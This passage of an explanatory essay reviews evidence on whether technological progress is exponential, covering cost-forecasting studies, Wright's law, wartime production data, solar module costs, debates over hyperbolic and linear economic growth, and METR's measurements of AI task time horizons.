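If shocks were independent, the standard deviation of the error in y would be 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. Correcting for runs of shocks raises it to 1.03. About 95% of outcomes should fall within two standard deviations, a range that runs from the central forecast divided by about 7.9 to the central forecast multiplied by about 7.9. The same method gives the figures for earlier years.

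| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% band | Chance of a price no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

The top of the band for 2030 is about 60 times its bottom. But the forecast is still useful for some decisions, because most of the band lies far below the starting price. If a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and never got cheaper, solar would undercut it after about 11 years on the central forecast.

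### How widely the rates vary

| Technology | Yearly data points | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% | 12 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | 5% | 14 years |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 years |

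These figures, based on Farmer and Lafond's estimated drifts, all describe exponential improvement, but DNA sequencing became cheaper by a larger factor in one year than aluminium did in 40. Technologies that improved faster also did so less steadily, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit of drift, so forecasts for them have wider error bands.

Most technologies have no usable cost record, so Singh and Triulzi (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents instead. They sorted 97% of US patents into about 1,700 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They then estimated each domain's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the patent citation network, a method that earlier work had tested.

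Estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for the management of client-server networks. Performance in the slowest domain takes about 37 years to double, while in the fastest it more than triples every year. Most of the fastest-improving domains are in software. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of how fast it improved. These rates are inferred from patents, and most domains have no record of actual performance to check them against.

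Some technologies have hardly fallen in price. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond report that coal still cost about as much as in 1890, and that research on more than a hundred minerals found similarly flat prices. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so coal's flat price limits how cheap that electricity can become. Power stations turn about a third of coal's energy into electricity. Even doubling that share would halve the fuel cost only once, whereas the price of solar modules halves about every seven years.

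Airliners cruise at around 900 km/h, about as fast as the first Boeing 707s did in the late 1950s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, but it had no successor. Airliners have improved in other ways since the 707, becoming safer and more fuel-efficient.

The productivity of drug research fell exponentially from 1950 to 2010. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years. The analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The research cost includes failed projects and the trials that regulators require, and the measure doesn't account for how good the resulting drugs were. The trend shows that better tools need not make the final product cheaper, even though DNA sequencing, one of the tools of drug research, became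 cheaper faster than anything else in the table.

### Why the records flatter technology

These exceptions matter because Farmer and Lafond removed cases like them from their tests. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. That was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but the remaining 53 can't show how common improvement is.

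Excluding technologies that fail the test for falling costs may also make the forecasts look better than they were. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for twenty could fail the test, and its bad forecasts would then be left out. A forecaster in 2013 could not know which technologies would pass such a test in 2030, so the 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper by then is probably somewhat low, at least as a guide to technologies in general.

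The records were unrepresentative even before any were removed, because the database's compilers relied on published studies, and a product that fails early leaves no long series to publish. Much of the data on chemicals comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which was promoting the idea that costs fall with experience. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half the technologies at random made little difference to how errors grew. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies, but it can't correct a bias that most of the records share.

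A cost record can also understate progress, since a television counts as one unit whether its picture is good or bad. The main result holds despite both problems. Once a technology has a long record of getting cheaper, it tends to keep getting cheaper at about the same rate for another decade or two.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that production, not time, makes products cheaper. Under Wright's law,

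C = C₁Z^(−b),

where C is the cost of one unit, Z is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost responds. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Suppose a machine costs $100 once a factory has made 1,000 of them, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total made doubles. The machine will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. If the factory makes 1,000 machines a year, it reaches these totals after two, four and eight years, so each 20% cut takes twice as long as the one before. To cut the cost by 20% every year, the factory has to double the total it has made every year. Under Wright's law, then, progress is exponential only as long as production grows exponentially, and it slows once the market stops growing.

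The usual explanation for why a technology improves as its cumulative production grows is learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better ways to make a product as they make more of it. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions another explanation for the same pattern, which is that high cumulative production may be a sign that a technology is profitable, and profit attracts people and money to improve it.

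### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

If production grows exponentially, so does the running total. Put Z = Z₀e^(rt) into Wright's law and the result is

C = C₁Z₀^(−b) × e^(−brt),

which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of br. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Solar modules fit his identity almost exactly. In Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and b was 0.380, which corresponds to a 23% fall in price per doubling. Multiplying the two gives a yearly rate of 0.121. The rate measured directly from prices, without any production data, was also 0.121.

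Even when production is irregular, its effect is hard to tell from the effect of time, because a running total smooths out the ups and downs. If yearly growth in production averages 10% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, growth in the running total has a standard deviation of only about two points. The total grows so steadily over time that a statistical test can hardly separate the two effects.

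In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six proposed laws by using them to forecast past costs for 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on yearly output instead of cumulative production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that past production adds some information. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between the laws.

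Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. Wright's law also had an advantage, because they supplied the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. For an ordinary forecast to a given date, Moore's law is simpler and nearly as accurate. They also cite research by Christopher Magee and others, who found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This is evidence that time drives improvement, though patents measure experience only indirectly.

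Forecasting contests can't show what would happen if a government raised production, because lower prices also increase sales. The economist William Nordhaus built a small model of this problem. Suppose outside science cuts a product's cost by 10% a year, and producing more of it does nothing to lower the cost. Demand grows by 20% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Sales and cumulative production then grow by about 30% a year. A researcher who compared cost with cumulative production would estimate b at 0.10/0.30, or one third, and conclude that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 21%. That is close to what people expect from Wright's law, but in this example the cost would fall just as fast if the government bought none of the product.

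### American factories in the Second World War

To separate the effect of production from that of time, researchers need a case in which production rose for reasons unrelated to cost and then stopped rising. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) finds one in American production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories made about two thirds of the equipment that both sides produced. The armed forces ordered what they needed in battle, and a review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The War Production Board had already dropped price from its criteria for awarding contracts in March 1942 and put speed of delivery first.

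Orders then levelled off or fell as the needs of the war changed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling. Wright's law predicts this, since the running total keeps rising even when monthly production drops. But the hours would also be expected to fall if time were the cause, so a single vehicle can't show which is responsible. The study needed many products whose output rose and fell at different times.

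Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including figures from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Diana Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has indexes of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

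For each set they estimated

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log Z),

where a is the monthly fall that happens whatever the level of production. In the labour data, cumulative production grew by 20.1% a month and b was 0.217, so production accounts for a fall of 4.4% a month. The remaining 2.2% is due to time, a third of the total.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to time |
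|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Both the earlier version of the paper and the one published in the *Journal of Economic History*, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), conclude that production and time mattered about equally. Labour hours fell much faster than costs, perhaps because the labour data come mostly from the aircraft industry, which was improving quickly, or because factories were replacing labour with machines.

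The evidence is strongest for labour. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each product have its own time trend, the labour results did not change, but the effect of production on contract prices disappeared. The contract-price estimate used only seven series and was too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war, such as by assuming that earlier production of fighter planes equalled 20% of wartime output. Under other plausible guesses, time often had a larger role, but never more than about 70%.

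The word "time" is also misleading here because it covers every improvement that did not depend on how much of a particular product had been made, such as ideas from other industries, better management and military research. The study had no monthly research data for each product, so some effects of research may appear under time and some under production. During the war, the government's mobilisation of industry caused many of these improvements, so a large share for time does not mean that costs would have fallen as fast in peacetime.

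The results also do not transfer easily to modern technologies. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas solar panels have changed greatly since 1980. Responses to production also varied. Prices paid by the branch that bought ordinary goods such as clothing rose during the war, and the study left that branch out of its main price estimate.

### What made solar panels cheaper

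Factory records can show that production matters without showing how. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) instead uses an engineering model of module costs, which fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars between 1980 and 2012. The model adds up the costs of silicon, other materials, and expenses such as labour, electricity and equipment that shrink per module as plants get bigger. It then divides the total by the module's power, allowing for faulty products, to get the cost per watt.

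When many things improve at once, it isn't obvious how much each one saved. Using less silicon, for example, saves more money while silicon is expensive. Kavlak and colleagues solve this by multiplying the proportional effect of each change by a representative cost for the period. From 1980 to 2001, the share of sunlight that solar modules turned into electricity rose from 8% to 13%. Multiplying the logarithm of 13/8, which is 0.486, by the representative cost of about $12.30 per watt shows that this increase saved about $6 of the $25 total per watt.

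| Cause | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

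No single cause dominated the whole period, which may help explain why cost fell so steadily. Larger factories became more important as efficiency gains contributed less. A typical plant's yearly output rose from 1 megawatt of modules in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. The figures in the last column depend on measuring the fall in dollars. Nearly nine tenths of the dollar saving came before 2001, but cost fell at a faster percentage rate afterwards, so measuring in percentages would attribute more of the fall to larger factories.

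Kavlak and colleagues grouped these causes by the kind of activity behind them. They credited research with better efficiency, larger wafers, lower silicon use and half of the saving on other materials. In all, they attributed 59% of the fall to research, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing. Most of the rest came from outside the industry, which for years used wafers that chip makers had rejected. The grouping requires judgement, since factory experience may also have helped manufacturers use less silicon.

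The small share attributed to learning by doing is consistent with Wright's law, which describes solar prices well, because the law relates cost to cumulative production without specifying why they move together. As the market grows, companies can fund bigger factories and have more reason to do research, and both make panels cheaper even if workers learn little on the job.

For this reason, Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market. This figure combines the contributions of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that companies did half the research and that their work was as productive as public research. If company research had achieved nothing, the share would be roughly a third. In both figures, they also attribute all the growth in factory size to policy, although some buyers would have wanted solar panels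 anyway.

The solar researcher Martin Green objects to the whole engineering breakdown in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), arguing that it overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar panels would probably still be expensive. The breakdown can show that larger factories saved money, but not whether anyone would have built them if a few people had made different decisions.

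### What the answer means for policy

Suppose a product's cost falls at a rate of 10% a year while its cumulative production grows at 30%. If production is the whole cause, b is one third, and a government that bought enough to double cumulative production at once would cut the cost by 21%, as much as the trend would in 2.3 years. If production explains only half of the fall, roughly as in the wartime data, the purchase would cut the cost by 11%, as much as the trend would in a little over a year. If time is the whole cause, the purchase would not lower the cost.

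The effect of a single large purchase on cost also fades. If production otherwise continued as before, ordinary output would raise cumulative production about 20-fold over the next ten years, and the early purchase would make up only about 5% of the total. Even if production alone drove costs down, the cost would then be less than 2% lower than without the purchase. The benefit lasts longer if the lower price attracts new buyers who keep production growing.

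Changing the pace requires production to grow faster. If the government could raise that growth from 30% to 60% a year, the cost would fall by 20% a year if production were the whole cause of the decline, 15% if it were half the cause, and still 10% if it had no effect. But production can't grow at 60% a year for long, because the market eventually fills up.

If only time matters, a buyer who can wait should wait, since buying early means paying more for the same product without making it cheaper for anyone else. There may be other reasons to buy early, such as cutting pollution sooner. A government might still speed up progress by paying for research, because "time" in these studies includes advances in other fields. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23% of the fall in solar costs came from developments outside the solar industry. A programme that only bought solar panels would have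 done little to produce those developments.

The wartime results support a mixed policy. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recommend both buying a particular product and supporting innovation more broadly. They suggest first checking whether that product has a record of getting cheaper as production grows.

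## Whether progress across the whole economy is exponential

Individual technologies improve at such different rates that none of them can show how fast a whole economy progresses. Researchers who study whole economies disagree about the pattern of growth. Some think the growth rate has been rising for thousands of years. Growth theory usually assumes that productivity grows by a steady percentage each year, but *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that it follows a straight line.

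### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and they announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumed that they were joking.

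The formula worked well for another thirty years. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, slightly fewer than the 5.3 billion then alive. According to the website article *End of the world in 2026?*, the real population dropped below the curve around 2000. For the start of 2026 the formula gives 205 billion. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026) gives the actual figure for 2026 as 8.3 billion.

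Population growth had begun to slow much earlier. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates the peak to 1963, at over 2% a year, and growth had fallen below 1% by 2020. The formula implies growth of only about 1.55% in 1963, rising every year afterwards. Because population had been growing faster than the formula implied, it stayed above the formula's curve for decades after growth began to slow.

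Kremer supplied an economic mechanism. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions for all to use. With A for technology, p for population and g for research productivity,

(dA/dt)/A = gp.

For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Land was fixed, so doubling the number of farmers did not double the harvest. If land earns a third of income, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, output is A · p^(2/3) and income per person is A / p^(1/3). Population rises until income is back at subsistence, which makes p proportional to A³. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology:

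(dp/dt)/p = 3gp.

The growth rate is proportional to the number of people, p, so growth is hyperbolic. This holds even if ideas don't build on one another. If each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with p^(2/3) instead of p, and the formula still reaches infinity in a finite time.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates that go back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. He also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania had fewer tools than Australia, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference,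 the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could farm, so size may not be the reason.

In Kremer's theory, the feedback between population and technology eventually ends. As technology speeds up, population can't grow fast enough to use up the gains, so incomes rise, and richer parents have fewer children. Our World in Data reports that the global average fell from over five children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. More ideas no longer lead to more people, although AI that can do research might restore the feedback.

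Richer societies can also spend more on research without having more children. In a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman therefore modelled world output, which rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. In his model, the growth rate can rise with output, and random shocks can raise or lower growth. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

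The model fits the last two centuries less well than the long run. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data up to one date and forecast the next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model implies. On a simpler version of the curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year from the 2019 level. The world economy has been growing by about 3%. Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

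### How much the ancient figures can support

Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind these curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could reverse the conclusion that growth sped up. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population thus rose 2.5-fold between the year 1 and 1500. At that pace it would have risen about 450-fold in the 10,000 years before, but it rose only 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If 250 million people were alive in the year 1, however, the later pace would give a 34-fold rise over 10,000 years. The actual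 rise would have been 62-fold, so growth would have slowed down. Paul Christiano, who defends the hyperbolic view in the comments on Garfinkel's post, accepts that the figure for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Garfinkel also fitted a more flexible curve to the population data up to 1700, in which the growth rate varies with a power of population. A power of 0 means exponential growth and a power of 1 means Kremer's version. The confidence interval for the power ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. He thinks a one-off shift from farming to industry explains the later acceleration at least as well.

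Roodman replied that any power above 0 eventually makes output infinite, and that his own estimate for world output is about 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Christiano added that a theory of separate eras has more adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any history. He also pointed out that growth kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

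Growth certainly sped up between 1500 and 1950. Nobody knows whether it had been speeding up for thousands of years before that, and a forecaster needs that longer trend to justify a date such as 2047.

### Why economists assume steady growth

Over the past century, output per person in industrial countries grew at a fairly stable percentage rate. Robert Solow calculated US total factor productivity (TFP) for 1909 to 1949 and wrote that its growth looked almost constant apart from random fluctuations, though he noticed a faster pace after about 1930.

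Constant growth is also a convenient assumption. In Solow's theory, technology improves at a fixed percentage rate for reasons outside the model, and the economy then settles into steady growth. Roodman points out that Solow in effect built that outcome into the model. The assumption also keeps the model from predicting infinite output at a finite date. Solow joked that growing past any bound eventually is different from growing to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

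In the 2023 version of his paper, Philippon points out that models such as Romer's, which explain technology by research, produce exponential growth only if the number of new ideas is proportional to the number of existing products. Suppose an economy with 1,000 products invents 20 more each year. To keep growing exponentially, it must invent 40 a year when it has 2,000 products, with the same number of people. If it still invents 20, growth is linear. Philippon sees no reason why the flow of ideas should keep rising.

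### Growth in a straight line

If a country's TFP starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every year, it grows by 2% in the first year. After fifty years TFP is 2, so the same 0.02 increase is growth of only 1%.

| Year | Linear: level | Linear: growth rate | Exponential at 2%: level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.7% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.4% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 2.69 |
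| 100 | 3.00 | 0.7% | 7.24 |

After ten years the linear and exponential levels differ by less than 2%, so it takes a long record to distinguish them. Philippon used a database of 23 countries that starts in 1890. Since 1947, US TFP has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. When he estimated both trends on data from 1947 to 1983 and extended them to 2019, the linear forecast stayed close to the actual figures and the exponential one ended far too high.

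To see whether this could be luck, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential, with the same average and the same yearly variation as in the United States. In about 2% of them, linear forecasts won by as wide a margin as in the real data. The share was about 4% among the histories in which growth happened to slow down.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more formal test on US data up to 2022. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who studies research productivity.) They first gave the exponential model 90% of the weight and the linear model 10%, then shifted the weights according to how well each had forecast TFP ten years ahead. The weights hardly moved until about 1970. By the end, the linear model had nearly all the weight, and its average squared error was less than half the exponential model's.

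In data since 1950, the linear model forecast TFP better than the exponential model in 22 of 23 countries. Its typical error was about a quarter of the exponential model's in New Zealand, 57% in the United States and 81% in Japan. The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its list of errors. TFP also rose in nearly straight lines in South Korea and Taiwan during their economic booms. The result for China was unclear because its growth took off around 1980.

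Many of the countries slowed down in the same decades, so these are not 23 independent tests. Jones and colleagues also concede that they can't rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. In the abstract of a later version, they call US growth "conditionally additive". The evidence against a constant percentage growth rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line.

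When TFP grows linearly, living standards grow faster than linearly, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. If capital receives a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power 1.5. As TFP rises from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour rises from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2. The second increase is larger in absolute terms but smaller as a percentage.

### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

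Philippon joined US TFP since 1930 to a rough estimate for earlier centuries, which he derived from British output per person. He found that this longer record has long straight stretches, with a sudden rise in the yearly gain between them, so a single straight line does not fit it.

| Period | TFP at start (1930 = 1) | Gain per year | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
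| 1650–1830 | 0.3 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 1.0 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the break in 1930 to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, decades after their invention. The one in 1650 is harder to explain because it came before the Industrial Revolution. People may have been working longer hours, which would raise output per person and look like better technology in his estimate.

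In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Jason Crawford accepts the evidence for linear growth in the twentieth century but replies that the acceleration happens at the breaks. The yearly gain rose more than fourfold in 1830 and ninefold in 1930, so growth over the whole period is much faster than linear. Philippon suggests that the chance of a break in any year is at most 1%. Crawford objects that this doesn't explain why breaks should get larger or closer together, and he asks why computers have not caused one. At 1% a year, the chance of no break between 1930 and 2026 is 38%, so the lack of one is not surprising.

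The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In Philippon's own sketch of the long run, the yearly gain in each new period is proportional to the level technology has already reached, so growth over many periods would be exponential on average, in irregular steps. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead should extend the straight line and allow for a modest chance of a break, but should expect technology to rise far above that line over several centuries.

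The shape of growth also affects how long the benefits of faster progress last. Philippon calculates that if the 1930 break had come in 1910, US TFP in 2020 would have been 58% higher under exponential growth, because every later gain would have built on the early one, but only 10% higher under linear growth. He considers the larger figure wildly implausible and concludes that the case for research subsidies is weaker than economists usually assume. However, his calculation takes the dates of the breaks as given. A subsidy that brought the next break forward could be worth far more than one that added a little to the yearly gain.

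### How exponential parts can make a linear whole

An economy's productivity growth is roughly the sum of each sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of spending. Suppose one sector improves by 10% a year forever and the rest do not improve.

| Year | Fast sector's productivity | Its share of spending | Overall growth rate | Overall productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
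| 25 | 11 | 13.3% | 1.3% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 117 | 10% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 3.0 |

The fast sector grows exponentially throughout, while overall productivity rises in a straight line. The fast sector's share of spending shrinks because its products keep getting cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for it. Light now takes up very little of a household's budget, for example. A growing share of spending goes to services such as haircuts and nursing, which still take much of a worker's time per customer. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

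The example shows only that a linear total is possible. The total is linear if the share falls at exactly the right speed. If buyers respond strongly to lower prices, the share grows and the whole economy speeds up. Spending on AI chips, for example, has soared even though each dollar buys more computing. Something similar might explain the break of 1930, since electricity could raise overall productivity only once factories used a lot of it.

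### The slowdown since 1970

Robert Gordon gives the best-known account of the slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He calculates that US TFP has grown barely a third as fast since 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. In his view, the great inventions of the late nineteenth century changed nearly every part of life, and many of those changes could happen only once, such as bringing running water into homes or raising the speed of travel from that of a horse to that of a jet. Computers revived growth from about 1994 to 2004, but Gordon thinks they mainly changed entertainment, communication and information, which make up a limited part of what people buy.

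On Philippon's reading, US technology did not slow down at all. The yearly gain stayed about the same, so the percentage had to fall. His figures for other countries, in units of US TFP in 1947, do show a slowdown in some of them:

| Economy | Average yearly gain, 1947–1990 | Average yearly gain, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
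| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |

The euro area and Japan were catching up with the United States in the first period, so one would expect their gains to slow somewhat when that ended. But the end of catching up does not explain why their gains then fell well below American ones. Since they could use much the same technology as Sweden and Denmark, the cause probably lies in how they adopted it or in their economies more broadly, not in the technology itself.

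Gordon and Philippon agree on the numbers for the United States but disagree about what kind of growth was normal. Gordon attributes the fast growth before 1970 to unusually important inventions. Philippon also finds that something exceptional happened around 1930, but in his account the later fall in the percentage growth rate needs no further explanation.

Both rely on TFP, which may miss free products and improvements in quality. Philippon points out that output per hour has followed the path that linear TFP implies, so errors in measuring capital can't explain the linear trend. But TFP and output per hour use the same prices to calculate output, so any error in those prices would affect both. Better measurement could plausibly change the slope of the line, but restoring exponential growth would take a large correction. For US TFP to have kept growing at its 1947 rate of 2.5%, statisticians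 would now have to be missing about 1.6 percentage points more growth a year than they missed then.

Recent US figures are somewhat better. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 1.8% a year from late 2019 to mid-2025, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and an average of 2.1% since 1947. The linear trend, with investment keeping pace, implies about 1.3% now. Part of this half-point gap arises because the 1.3% covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity hardly grows. The rest could easily be chance. If yearly growth varies as much as TFP growth did after the war, an average over five and a half years is uncertain by about half a percentage point, as much as the whole gap. A lasting rise of that size would take more than twenty years to detect clearly, but a jump as large as the one around 1930 should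 be visible within a few years.

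## Whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially

A change of pace in a whole economy can take decades to confirm. A new leading AI model appears every few months, so a change in the pace of AI progress should become visible much sooner, if researchers have a scale with no maximum score. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, built the most widely cited scale of this kind, which measures an AI's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. On that scale, AI has improved at least exponentially since 2019. Critics dispute whether the growth will soon level off and whether it extends beyond the kind of task METR tests.

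### How METR measures a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR wrote 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

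p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and h is the 50% time horizon. The constant k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes k about 0.86.

With that value, an AI with a horizon of 40 hours completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and 12% of 400-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than about 12 minutes. A horizon of one working week therefore doesn't mean that the AI can replace a worker for a week. It also doesn't mean that the AI works for a week, since METR ignores how long the AI takes.

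### A shrinking doubling time

OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-5, from August 2025, could complete tasks that take around three hours, 5,400 times as long. That is 12.4 doublings in 2,366 days, or one every 191 days. METR's estimate, which uses all the leading models in between, is close to that.

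| METR's tasks | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 version | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original version | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 version | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 version | Recent models | About 110 days | About 10-fold |

Growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run average, so the whole record is superexponential, but how much faster is less certain. When METR (2026) added long tasks and replaced some others in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the choice of tasks alone can evidently change the estimate by about a fifth.

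Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded within weeks that her forecast was too low. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours and gave a one in five chance to anything above 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

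METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon reached the top of Cotra's range more than a month before the end of the year.

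The individual estimates are much less precise than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model passed nearly every task in the suite and the estimate depended on its few failures. In January, METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Eight curves and the arrival of reasoning models

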